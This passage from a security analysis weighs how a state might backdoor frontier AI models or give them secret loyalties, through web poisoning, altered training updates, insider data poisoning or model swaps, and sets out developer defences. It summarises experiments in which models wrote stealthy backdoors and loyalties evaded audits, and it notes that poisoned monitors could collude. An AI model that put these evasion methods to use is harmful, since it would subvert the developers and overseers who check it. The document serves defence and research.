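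Banerjee and Aarne consider nation states the most likely to attack a model's integrity, but think the risk of attribution restrains them. A state caught hacking an American company faces diplomatic consequences and possible retaliation. They add that even states have a limited supply of undisclosed software flaws and may not want to use one on a less important target. Both considerations favour poisoning. It probably leaves more evidence than tampering, but the evidence is less incriminating.

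### Whether changes to parameters are easy to detect

Banerjee and Aarne also rank poisoning first, though they call pretraining poisoning a "spray and pray" operation because the attacker can't control whether the poisoned text survives filtering or affects the model as intended. They give direct changes to the parameters a lower priority because they consider such changes relatively easy to detect.

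They give two examples of direct changes. In pruning, the attacker sets parameters to zero, and the zeros reveal the tampering. Adding random noise causes a sharp rise in loss, which developers would see when they compared the model with earlier saved versions.

Both examples damage a model without teaching it a new behaviour, so an attacker who wanted a backdoor would have little reason to use them. It matters more whether a developer would notice a small change aimed at one behaviour, and recent experiments suggest that ordinary checks would miss it.

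In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) gave language models the parameters of smaller neural networks and asked them to add a backdoor. The most successful, GPT-6 Astra, edited a model with half a billion parameters that sorted news articles by subject. It changed 0.02% of the parameters without running the model or seeing any of its training data. The edited model then put all 1,710 test articles containing the trigger in the attacker's chosen category. Its accuracy on ordinary articles fell only from 94.8% to 94.5%.

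In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a language model edit three open models of up to 3 billion parameters, testing its edits as it worked. Across 18 sessions, which cost $1.74 each on average, the edits made the models classify positive reviews as negative 99.2% of the time when a trigger was present. General test scores stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. One edit changed only 6,144 parameters. Liu and colleagues conclude that routine benchmarks and perplexity checks miss such changes.

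*Stealth edits to large language models* (2024) already described highly specific edits that an attacker could often make on a laptop, and gave theoretical results on how hard they are to detect.

These findings undermine the claim that direct changes are easy to spot, at least by the signs that Banerjee and Aarne mention. They do not show that tampering with updates would work. The people who made the edits had a complete copy of a finished model, and their backdoors only changed which label the model chose. The success rates were also measured without further training after the edit, whereas a model tampered with during pretraining would still have a lot of training ahead.

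Practice also mattered in Liu and colleagues' sessions. The first backdoors activated even on strings that only resembled the trigger, which raised errors on those inputs by 25 to 55 percentage points. Repeated testing cut that increase to less than 4 points. An attacker who can alter an update but has no copy of the model to practise on may do little better than those first attempts.

On the other hand, a small change may be harder to detect during training than in a finished model. A developer can check a finished model by comparing its hash with a trusted one. Banerjee and Aarne themselves point out that this is much harder during training, because the parameters keep changing, so there is no stable hash to compare. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning on clean data changed more than 99.99% of the parameters, so the fact that a few parameters had changed would not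 by itself reveal tampering.

Screening the updates themselves is also an unproven defence. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that existing defences of this kind were built for classifiers, and that backdoor detectors for language models examine one model in isolation. Chen and colleagues' defence for language models is an exception, but it cannot protect a run with only two sites.

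Banerjee and Aarne's ranking may still be right, but for a different reason. Anyone can publish text, while changing parameters requires access that developers try hard to prevent. This reason doesn't apply to an attacker who already has that access.

### What else the same access allows

An attacker who can alter updates often has enough access to use a simpler method, and their options depend on what they control. A stolen key for one link gives access only to the traffic on that link. A compromised training server may also hold training data and a copy of the model, and a storage administrator's account may give access to every dataset and saved model the developer has.

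Poisoning post-training data is one alternative. Most of this data is private, so the attacker usually needs an insider or a break-in. Banerjee and Aarne expect a higher success rate than for web poisoning, because someone inside can study the filters and write text that passes them. They also think developers probably vet this data less strictly than web text. Because post-training comes late, less training follows that could weaken the backdoor.

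A language model failed to filter out examples poisoned with a method called Phantom Transfer, even after its operators told it exactly how the attack worked. This removes much of the stealth advantage that altered updates might have had over poisoned data.

An attacker could also train a backdoored copy in private and substitute it for the real model. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) suggests that swapping a deployed model could be much easier than a sophisticated poisoning attack. The attacker can test the copy for as long as they like, and the developer does no further training that might erase the backdoor. Forethought suspects that frontier companies do not yet reliably prevent such swaps, though it presents the whole piece as a rough research note. Banerjee and Aarne, who rank other direct changes low, also worry about swaps. But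 a hash check on the deployed model would reveal a swap.

The attacker could also target the software that monitors the model. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites a 2026 experiment in which 32 poisoned fine-tuning examples were enough to backdoor a safety classifier, a smaller model that screens for harmful content. The loss of robustness was too small for the testers to notice. A backdoored monitor does not make the main model malicious, but it could let through misuse it should block.

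Finally, a state could steal the model. It could then use the model itself, and would still have it if the developer later found and removed a backdoor. The attacker could also use the stolen copy to practise either tampering with updates or poisoning data. Forethought lists as an open question whether someone with a copy taken partway through training could find innocent-looking training text that reproduces a malicious change to the model's parameters. If that worked, a state could use one break-in to design the poisoned text, then plant it without breaking in again.

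These alternatives make the choice between poisoning web text and altering updates somewhat artificial. A state with no access would poison web text, while one with good access would probably poison post-training data, swap the model or steal it. Altering updates suits the cases in between, where the attacker can reach the traffic but not the machines at either end.

An intelligence service may have broken into a telecommunications company's routers years earlier, for ordinary spying, and later find that a training run's updates pass through them. If the developer relied on the line being private instead of encrypting it, or left a link's encryption in a test setting, the service could alter the updates without entering the developer's systems.

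Even for an attacker who has compromised the link between sites, updates may not be the best target. Developers also copy whole models between sites, such as when they send a finished model to the data centres that serve customers. The attacker would need to alter that copy only once, after training ended. But the developer can check a finished file against a hash sent by another route. Only the site that has just computed an update has the correct version, so a receiving site that trusts a compromised connection has nothing to compare the update with unless it repeats the computation.

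The link between sites is therefore the best place to attack a developer that guards stored data and signs every saved model but trusts whatever arrives from the other site. It is even more attractive late in training, when a change is more likely to last, and to a state that wants to leave investigators as little evidence as possible.

### How ambitious the backdoor is

The best route also depends on what the state wants the model to do. A crude trigger, such as one that makes the model produce gibberish, needs the smallest amount of poisoned data, but it has little use beyond disrupting a rival's service at a chosen moment. Getting an AI agent to reliably take a specific action, such as running a particular command on one organisation's computers, is much more useful to a spy but needs far more poisoned data.

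A broad secret loyalty is the most ambitious goal. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* calls the actor that the model secretly serves the "principal", which could be a state, a company or a single executive. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* ranks such models by how many circumstances activate the loyalty and by how freely the model chooses what to do. Both scales run from a crude trigger at the bottom to a model that looks for opportunities in every conversation and decides for itself how to exploit them.

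Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built a limited version. They fine-tuned models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already showed signs of extreme views. The models did so in about 70% of suitable test conversations and almost never for other politicians. Auditors who could only talk to the models and did not know which politician to ask about could not reliably tell them from normal models.

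The loyalty took far more data than a simple backdoor. In the same training set-up, a backdoor that gave a fixed reply to a fixed phrase worked every time after fewer than 900 examples. The loyalty needed about 60,000 conversations, many of which taught the model when not to act. The loyalty was also fragile. When an automated auditor that knew the politician and the circumstances led the conversation, each of the main models showed the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its 20 conversations. Versions trained on more diluted poison hardly showed it.

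Researchers disagree about how far this extends. The online essay *how secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* argues that a secret loyalty needs more data than a simple trigger because the model has to pursue a goal in situations the attacker did not foresee. A commenter objected that a large model already knows who the Chinese Communist Party is, what it wants and how a secret supporter would behave, so training would only have to switch that role on. The author agreed that the model would already know this, but still expected a lasting disposition to take more data.

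Lamerton and Roger's result favours the author, but it applies only to training on example conversations. Hu and colleagues found it much more effective to train on documents that state a rule than on conversations that demonstrate it, so an attack using such documents might need less data. Nobody has yet planted a broad loyalty through web text, and Banerjee and Aarne doubt that such an indirect method is precise enough.

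A state might create a secret loyalty in two steps. It would first plant a password that removes a model's safety limits, an attack that Forethought describes. An insider could then use the unlocked model to help put the loyalty into its successors. The password is a much simpler backdoor than the loyalty, so web poisoning could in principle plant it. But the jailbreak trigger that Zhang and colleagues planted in pretraining data did not make models less safe after post-training, so the first step is unproven.

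To give a model a broad loyalty, a state would want to train it on a large amount of its own data, test the result and correct mistakes. It could do all of this if it had access to post-training or a chance to swap the model. It could do so by altering updates only if its private copy stayed close enough to the real model.

### An example with invented numbers

A simple formula shows how these considerations combine:

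expected value = a·s·V − C − d·L

Here a is the chance of getting the access the attack needs, which for web poisoning means getting enough text into the corpus, and s is the chance that the backdoor then survives into the finished model and works. V is what a working backdoor is worth to the state, C is the cost of the attempt, d is the chance of discovery, and L is the penalty if that happens.

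Every number below is invented, and the units are arbitrary. The goal is a dependable agent action worth 1,000 units. "Inside access" means poisoning post-training data or swapping the model.

| Route | a | s | C | d | L | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web poisoning | 0.60 | 0.20 | 10 | 0.20 | 100 | 90 |
| Altered updates, encrypted link | 0.05 | 0.40 | 50 | 0.10 | 500 | −80 |
| Inside access | 0.20 | 0.80 | 50 | 0.15 | 500 | 35 |

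For web poisoning, the first term is 0.60 × 0.20 × 1,000 = 120. Subtracting the cost of 10 and the expected penalty of 0.20 × 100 = 20 leaves 90. The expected penalty is lower than for the other routes because poisoned text is harder to attribute to a state. Altered updates are twice as likely to survive, but the attacker gets access only one time in twenty, so this advantage makes little difference.

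The next table changes one assumption at a time, except that the last row adds a larger penalty to a break in the cryptography.

| Situation | Web poisoning | Altered updates | Inside access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 90 | −80 | 35 |
| Strong data filters (a for poisoning falls to 0.10) | −10 | −80 | 35 |
| Only one developer should be hit (spillover costs 100) | −10 | −80 | 35 |
| Unencrypted link (a for updates rises to 0.50) | 90 | 100 | 35 |
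| Broken cryptography, secret not worth keeping (a = 0.50) | 90 | 100 | 35 |
| Broken cryptography, secret worth keeping (a = 0.50, L = 1,500) | 90 | 0 | 35 |

Strong filters and the need to hit a single developer both make poisoning less attractive, but they favour inside access over attacking the link between sites. Tampering with updates becomes the best option only if the link becomes easier to attack. With the other numbers unchanged, the chance of access must exceed 47.5% before tampering beats web poisoning. To tamper with updates, the attacker needs both a current copy of the model and a way past the encryption.

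A filter also has to be extremely good to have this effect. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text forces the attacker to plant a thousand times as much. If 250 documents would otherwise be enough, the attacker needs 250,000, which a state could still publish. If the backdoor requires 500,000, the total rises to 500 million, and web poisoning starts to look impractical. The same filter could therefore stop a backdoor meant to make an agent reliably take a particular action, but not a crude trigger.

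Changing the goal has just as large an effect. Suppose a crude trigger is worth only 100, and one planted through web text has an 80% chance of surviving. Web poisoning then scores 18, and the other two routes score below zero. Now suppose a broad loyalty is worth 10,000, with a survival chance of 1% for web poisoning, 20% for altered updates and 30% for inside access. Web poisoning then scores 30, altered updates 0 and inside access 475. The more a state hopes to gain, the more willing it should be to pay for a break-in and risk the blame.

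The two rows on broken cryptography differ because a state that can break a widely used encryption method has many other uses for that ability. Anyone who noticed the tampering might work out how the attacker got past the encryption, and the state could then lose a source of intelligence far more valuable than one backdoored model. It would usually do better to keep reading traffic quietly. Since the December 2026 disclosure, however, network operators have had a reason to replace the affected methods quickly. Replacement would make a break less useful, so a state that already held one would have less to lose by using it soon.

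## Where developers should spend security effort

Closing one route helps a developer less if the attacker can switch to another. In the invented example above, web poisoning was worth 90 units to the state and inside access 35. A perfect filter for poisoned text would reduce the state's gain by 55 units rather than 90, because the state would turn to inside access. Encrypting an exposed link would reduce it by only 10, because the state would go back to poisoning. By that comparison alone, encryption looks like a poor use of security effort, so it also matters what else each defence protects and how much it costs.

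### Encrypting the links between sites

Authenticated encryption on every link between sites stops anyone who controls only the link from altering updates. It also stops them from reading the updates or copying a finished model in transit, so a developer would want it even if nobody tried to plant a backdoor.

Encrypting the updates takes very little computing power. Asad and Grunseid (2026) found in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that a single processor core can encrypt about 13.9 gigabytes per second with AES-GCM, a common form of authenticated encryption. In the earlier example of a trillion-parameter model, a site that exchanges updates every 500 steps sends 3.2 gigabits per second, which would use about 3% of one core. A site that exchanges them at every step would need about 15 cores, in a building with many thousands of processors. These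 estimates cover only the encryption, which operators often run on dedicated network hardware.

Engineers have complained about the delay MACsec adds, mainly on short links. IEEE's *new requirements and challenges of network link security*, a 2024 slide presentation, gives this delay as more than 100 nanoseconds on a 400-gigabit link. With 64-byte packets, only 72.4% of the link's capacity remains usable. The presentation treats MACsec as too slow for connections inside an AI data centre. Neither the delay nor the lost capacity matters much between sites. Light takes about 5.6 milliseconds to travel 700 miles through fibre, more than 50,000 times the added delay. The lost capacity corresponds to 32 extra bytes per packet, which is less than 0.4% of a 9,000-byte packet.

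When developers secure the links between sites, new equipment may cost them more than lost speed. IEEE's *follow up discussion of ethernet link security for datacenter interconnection*, a later presentation, lists compatibility with existing devices as a requirement because network devices are expensive to replace.

### Encrypting traffic inside a machine

Reported slowdowns from encrypted training are much larger, but they concern links inside one machine. Confidential computing keeps data encrypted whenever it leaves a trusted processor, so that someone who controls the machine's operating system or probes its wiring cannot read or alter it. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, measured how much this slows training when several graphics processors (GPUs) in one machine train a model together. With four GPUs,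 a training step took 8 times as long on average and 41.6 times as long in the worst case.

The slowdown comes from the way GPUs average their gradients. They form a ring and pass pieces of the gradient around it, first to add the pieces up and then to distribute the totals. With n GPUs, each of these two phases takes n − 1 rounds, and in every round each GPU encrypts one piece and decrypts another. Training software also splits the gradient of a large model into k portions and averages each one separately. Each GPU therefore performs

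4·k·(n − 1)

encryptions and decryptions per training step. For the largest model in the study, k was 142, so four GPUs meant 1,704 operations each.

Nvidia had not released its software for this kind of training, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own encryption code and ran it on the GPUs. Their two largest models also processed only one example per GPU at a time, which left little computation to overlap with communication. Asad and Grunseid tested newer GPUs that support encryption on the links between them, and found that the protection reduced training speed on eight GPUs by 10% to 13%. They work for a confidential computing company, and they measured only performance, not whether the protection would withstand an attack. Still, their figure is probably the better guide to current hardware.

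Neither study measured traffic between machines or between sites. Lee and colleagues expect traffic between machines to be slower than traffic within one, because ordinary processors also have to decrypt and re-encrypt the data along the way.

Confidential computing protects against an intruder on the host machine, which link encryption does not. But it costs 10% of a frontier training run, which is a lot of money, and cheaper measures cover part of the same risk. Confidential computing makes most sense for a developer that trains on machines someone else operates.

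### Keys, endpoints and broken cryptography

Once the links between sites are encrypted, an attacker's next targets are the keys, the routers and the servers. Encrypting traffic all the way from one training server to the other removes the routers as a target. A developer can keep the keys in hardware that uses them without revealing them, and require two people to approve any change to network settings. These precautions also make the model harder to steal.

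Traffic inside a cluster needs separate attention. GPUs there often exchange data through remote direct memory access (RDMA), which *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (2026) describes as having no built-in encryption or authentication. It proposes encrypting the data in the network switch, which kept throughput high without burdening the servers' processors. To stop tampering, such a system would also have to authenticate the packets.

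*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI developers against the most capable states, would put two encryptors from different suppliers in series on every link between facilities, so that a flaw in one product would not expose the traffic. But two products that rely on the same broken algorithm could fail together, and the December 2026 disclosure makes that a practical concern. A developer could reduce the risk by setting up keys differently in each layer, for example with a post-quantum method in one and secret keys installed by hand in the other.

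Moving to post-quantum cryptography should be easier for a training network than for a public website, because the developer controls both ends of every link and doesn't have to wait for others to update their software. The developer should replace signatures at the same time as key agreement, since a broken signing key endangers updates more than broken key agreement does.

A simple extra check would detect tampering on the link between sites even if the encryption failed. Each site could hash every update it sends and every update it receives, and the developer could compare the two lists over a separate channel. At 32 bytes per hash, the list for 1,400 updates is about 45 kilobytes, small enough for a courier to carry on a memory stick. If a pair of hashes differed, the developer would return to the last good checkpoint. The check would not detect changes that a compromised server made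 to an update before hashing it.

Thiergart and colleagues go much further, proposing to keep the most sensitive models in enclaves with no direct network connection to one another. Any transfer too large for an enclave's capped outgoing connection would have to travel on encrypted physical media. They acknowledge that this could make multi-site training infeasible and suggest a speculative alternative, reinforcement learning with one exchange of gradients per day. In the earlier example, that would mean 81 exchanges over the run instead of 1,400. The cap is mainly meant to prevent theft. A developer worried only about tampering could get much of the benefit by sending the updates over the network and their hashes on physical media.

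### Replaying parts of the run

A developer can sign each checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, by hashing it and attaching a digital signature, which the next stage of training verifies before loading the file. This stops someone from swapping the file in storage, but it doesn't show that the model was sound when the developer signed it, because an altered update may already have changed the parameters.

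To find such a change, the developer has to load one checkpoint, repeat the training from there on the same text in the same order, and compare the result with the next checkpoint. If an update was tampered with, the two should differ.

Unfortunately, honest runs of the same computation don't always produce the same numbers. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a long sum can affect its result. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding from left to right gives 100, because 100.4 rounds to 100 both times. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. A GPU splits its sums among thousands of parallel units, and different models of GPU split them differently. *Hawkeye* (2026) points out that these small discrepancies can accumulate over a repeated run until the parameters differ.

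If a developer ignores small differences, an attacker could hide a small alteration among them. The problem is worse when an update covers 500 steps, because rounding errors have longer to grow.

Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, removed the ambiguity by fixing the order of every sum, the handling of random numbers and the sequence of the training text. They then trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens. Anyone can replay any step on an ordinary computer, including one with a different maker's chips, and get exactly the same bits. Replaying the whole run would be too much for any single auditor, so the team proposes that many people each check a few steps.

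On six machines, their software was about five times slower than an optimised version that did not guarantee identical results. Hashing the model added another 6 seconds to each step, though the team expects to remove most of that delay. The slowdown applies to the whole run, not only to the replayed steps, and no frontier developer is likely to accept it.

But a developer that checks its own run needs less. It can replay a step on the same type of machine, and most training software already has a deterministic mode for this. This should add much less overhead than matching results across chips from different makers, though Donaghy and colleagues did not measure it. The run that Douillard's team logged for exact replay suggests this is feasible for training across several sites.

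How much to replay depends on how many updates the attacker alters. If the developer replays a random share f of the updates and the attacker alters m of them, the chance of replaying at least one altered update is:

1 − (1 − f)^m

Replaying a random 1% of updates has a 99.3% chance of catching an attacker who altered 500 updates, a 63% chance if they altered 100, and only a 1% chance if they altered one. Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted a backdoor with a single update, so random checks would probably miss an attack like theirs. *ReplayAudit* (2026) examines using sealed records of each update's loss and size to help choose which fine-tuning updates to replay. This would help against an enlarged update, but in the earlier example, with only two sites, the altered update was just 2% larger than normal and would not stand out.

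A better plan might be to replay all of the last few percent of pretraining, since backdoors planted near the end are more likely to last. Replaying the last 5% would add about 5% to the compute used for pretraining.

Banerjee and Aarne would like developers to store a snapshot of the model at every step, along with the gradients, training text and random seeds, but they expect storage to become a bottleneck. For a trillion-parameter model trained for 700,000 steps, saving the parameters alone at every step would take 1.4 million terabytes. Saving them every 500 steps would take 2,800 terabytes, which a frontier developer could easily afford.

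None of this reveals poisoned text, because replaying the training on that text gives the same result. Donaghy and colleagues note that their method can expose a backdoor from undisclosed data, but a poisoned web page in the published corpus would pass every check.

### Why filters have to be nearly perfect

If an attacker gets N poisoned documents as far as a filter, and the filter catches a share r of them, the number that reach the corpus is:

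survivors = N·(1 − r)

In the 2025 experiments, 100 documents failed to plant a gibberish backdoor and 250 succeeded. If 250 poisoned documents reach a filter, it has to remove only 60% of them to leave 100. But attackers can easily publish more. If 40,000 reach the filter, about as many documents as one Pravda site had in Common Crawl, it has to remove 99.75%, and if a million do, it has to remove 99.99%. A backdoor involving an agent command may need far more documents, in which case the filter could miss a larger share of them and still prevent the backdoor.

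The formula makes filters look more predictable than they are. A filter that catches 99.9% of known attacks may catch nearly all of a new attacker's documents or nearly none, because one attacker's documents tend to resemble one another. Banerjee and Aarne describe two recent methods that make filters more likely to miss nearly all of an attacker's documents. One is Phantom Transfer, mentioned earlier. In the other, the model learned a trigger and a harmful behaviour by generalising from data that contained neither. Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique that detects either kind of data.

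Thiergart and colleagues treat poisoned data as malicious code. They would isolate all outside data until it had passed automated screening and human review, but they concede that the best current screening is not good enough against a sophisticated attacker. People also cannot review all the web text used for pretraining. The developers of Olmo 3 still had 9.7 billion documents after removing duplicates, and reading each for ten seconds would take about 15,000 working years. People can review post-training data, which is much smaller, or a sample of what the automated screening flags.

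A filter can raise many false alarms without doing much harm. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of those 9.7 billion documents, it flags 9.7 million clean ones, and even if it also catches 40,000 poisoned documents, they make up only 0.4% of everything flagged. Banerjee and Aarne worry that discarding so much clean data would make models less capable. But developers already discard most of what they collect, and losing another 0.1% would hardly matter unless the losses fell mainly on a subject the model needs, such as command-line instructions or security manuals.

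### Records, delays and rewriting

A provenance record lists where each document came from, when the crawler collected it and how the developer changed it. For machine-written text, Banerjee and Aarne would also record which model wrote it. The record helps developers find other poisoned documents once they've found one, and rescan old data when a better detector appears, but it doesn't stop poisoned pages from getting in.

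Protecting training data may be more valuable against insiders than against outsiders. Forethought wants companies to record all training data in a log that nobody can secretly change, so that an attacker cannot slip in unscreened documents. This protects post-training data, which a state with inside access would probably prefer to poison. A developer has to start the log before training begins, because it may be impossible to reconstruct afterwards.

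Holding back new or unvetted sources gives moderators, researchers and rival developers time to notice a campaign. This would help against timed Wikipedia edits, which moderators often remove quickly, and against newly registered propaganda sites, but the model would know less about recent events. A delay is weaker protection against a state, which can publish its text years in advance. Old pages can also contain new comments, so the developer would have to check whether earlier crawls of a page included a given comment.

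Rewriting web text with another model is a useful additional defense. In the test by Graf and colleagues, it removed most odd-looking triggers but left many planted opinions intact. A compromised rewriting model could also add poison. Banerjee and Aarne recommend particular care when a model generates its own training data, because of the subliminal learning described earlier.

Developers also need to protect the filters from spies. Banerjee and Aarne suggest splitting knowledge of how the filters work among several teams, though they accept that this slows research and could make the filters worse. They also suggest planting known malicious samples in the incoming data. If the filters miss them, someone may have tampered with the filters. This is one of the easiest measures, but it tests only for attacks the developer already knows.

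### What audits of the finished model can find

Auditing the model itself can reveal a backdoor regardless of how it got there. In the simplest kind of audit, a black-box audit, the auditor only gives the model prompts and examines the answers. This has little chance of finding a backdoor triggered by a rare string. Five random tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can form 10²⁵ sequences, and a million tests per second for a century would cover about 3 × 10¹⁵ of them.

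A trigger that is a topic or circumstance is easier to find, but only if the auditor thinks to ask about it. The auditors in Lamerton and Roger's experiment struggled to think of the right thing to ask about.

Forethought is more optimistic about the present. It judges that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in today's models, but expects this to change as models get better at keeping secrets. The two views may concern different kinds of model, since one that pursues a hidden goal all the time reveals it more often than one that acts only for a particular kind of user.

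White-box audits examine the model's parameters and internal activity. Banerjee and Aarne report that these audits often detect backdoors that black-box tests miss, and they want developers to run both at every checkpoint. But researchers who study these audits usually know which backdoor they planted. Forethought considers it an open question whether white-box methods can detect a password-triggered loyalty when the auditor has no examples of the password, and notes that one relevant method needs such examples. A clean audit is therefore weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

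Some of Forethought's proposals are meant to disable a backdoor without finding it. A developer could plant ten passwords of its own and train the model to ignore them, in the hope that the model also stops responding to the attacker's password. Or it could plant a master password that overrides all the others and include it in every prompt. Both are untested ideas for experiments.

Developers could learn much more about how well their audits work by planting harmless backdoors and asking a separate team to find them. Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to organise exercises in which security companies try to poison frontier models. Such exercises would measure how often audits detect realistic attacks, which is more useful than another audit that finds nothing in a model that may never have had a backdoor.

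### Limiting what an agent can do

A backdoored agent does less harm if it can't carry out the attacker's instructions. The command in Hu and colleagues' experiment downloaded a program from the attacker's server. An agent that could connect only to approved addresses couldn't have fetched it, whether the backdoor came from a web page or an altered update. Limiting connections also helps against ordinary mistakes and malicious instructions that an agent reads while it works.

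Banerjee and Aarne group such limits under AI control, which treats every model as possibly compromised. Their other examples include isolating agents from important systems, giving them narrow tasks, and monitoring their outputs and reasoning. These measures mainly burden users, who have to approve more actions or do without some features.

These limits work less well when the harmful output looks like normal work. An agent that writes a subtle flaw into a bank's software doesn't need to contact anyone, and the flaw takes effect after the code has left the sandbox. The code therefore has to be reviewed, increasingly often by another model. Banerjee and Aarne suggest buying models from several developers and having them check one another's work. This protects well against an altered update, which affects one developer's run, but is less reliable against web poisoning, because several developers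 may have trained on the same poisoned pages. A trigger that both models read could then make one write the flaw and the other overlook it. Forethought raises a similar danger for monitoring models.

### RAND's levels and the proposals for integrity

Many discussions of AI security use a scale from RAND (2024), a US research organisation. It runs from level 1, which is enough to stop amateurs, to level 5, which could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 4 is meant to stop the standard operations of leading state hackers. Each level builds on the measures below it. Level 2 includes encryption in transit, level 3 adds approval of sensitive actions by several people, and level 4 adds confidential computing. The experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply about the top of the scale. Some thought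 level 3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

RAND designed its security levels to prevent theft of a model's parameters and explicitly left out model integrity. Many of the measures also protect integrity, since an intruder who cannot reach the parameters cannot change them. But a developer could meet every requirement and still train on poisoned web text. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* later proposed a national programme that would also aim to prevent malicious modification and sabotage.

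Forethought sorts companies by the security measures they take, not by which attackers they can resist. Under its Plan C, a company only audits its finished models. Plan B adds reliable protection against model swaps, and Plan A also adds a tamper-proof record of all training data. Forethought suspects that frontier companies are at Plan C. It would give about 55% of additional research effort to Plan B, 40% to Plan A and 5% to Plan C. The problem under Plan C is ordinary security, which better machine learning methods can't fix.

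| Proposal | Main concern | Updates between sites | Training data | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Theft | Encryption in transit | Outside its scope | Controlled access and few copies |
| Thiergart and colleagues | Theft and sabotage by top states | Two encryptors, or physical media for the largest transfers | Isolation, screening and human review | Only signed code may use it |
| Banerjee and Aarne | Backdoors and secret loyalties | Repeatable training and records of each step | Provenance, filters and planted test samples | Hashes, audits and monitoring |
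| Forethought | Secret loyalties | Not covered | Tamper-proof record of everything | Protection against swaps, and audits |

None of these proposals binds developers. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, who say that contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it. RAND observed in 2024 that companies' voluntary safety frameworks tied security to a model's capabilities but did not yet set out concrete measures. A promise to reach one of RAND's levels would not by itself cover training integrity, because a developer could keep it without checking any training documents.

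According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice at frontier developers falls short of security level 5, and on the present path probably won't reach it before AI can automate AI research. In 2024, RAND considered level 5 unachievable, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that developers could now build level 5 facilities with proven technology. Those facilities would only run finished models, which is easier to do in isolation than training them. If a model had been backdoored at an earlier stage, it would bring the backdoor into the facility.

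### An order of spending

A reasonable developer would first confirm that every connection between sites uses authenticated encryption from server to server, that no test setting lets bad packets through, and that it can replace the affected cryptography quickly. For a developer that already encrypts its links, this mostly means checking, and spending more on them would add little.

Limits on agents should come next, because the attacker can't escape them by changing routes. Suppose these limits halve the value of a working backdoor in the invented example, from 1,000 to 500. The attacker's expected net payoff then falls from 90 to 30 for web poisoning, from 35 to −45 for inside access, and from 100 to 0 for tampering with an unencrypted link.

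Protection against intruders and insiders would come third. Signed checkpoints, tamper-proof data records and approval by several people guard against post-training poisoning, model swaps and altered updates, and most of these controls also make theft harder. Provenance records for web text can use the same system. Replaying the last part of pretraining could come next. Confidential computing could come after that, or earlier if the developer rents its machines.

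The strongest argument against this order is that internal security doesn't stop web poisoning, which a state without access would probably choose, and the filters and audits meant to stop it don't yet work well enough. In the invented example, web poisoning would still be worth 30 after the limits on agents took effect, and it would be the only route worth attempting. A developer that mainly fears a hidden agent command should therefore put data defences ahead of further internal security. One that fears a broad secret loyalty should do the opposite, because inside access was by far the best route to that goal, at 475 against 30.

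Research on filters and audits also takes years, so there is reason to fund it now even if it ranks low by immediate benefit. Forethought makes the same argument for starting before the worst attacks become possible. The two kinds of work need different people, so a large developer can do both at once. Network engineers can check the links while machine learning researchers plant harmless backdoors in the next training run. The ranking matters more for a smaller company, which may have one security team and no one to spare for research. It should probably secure its links and accounts, restrict its agents, and rely on published work for the rest.
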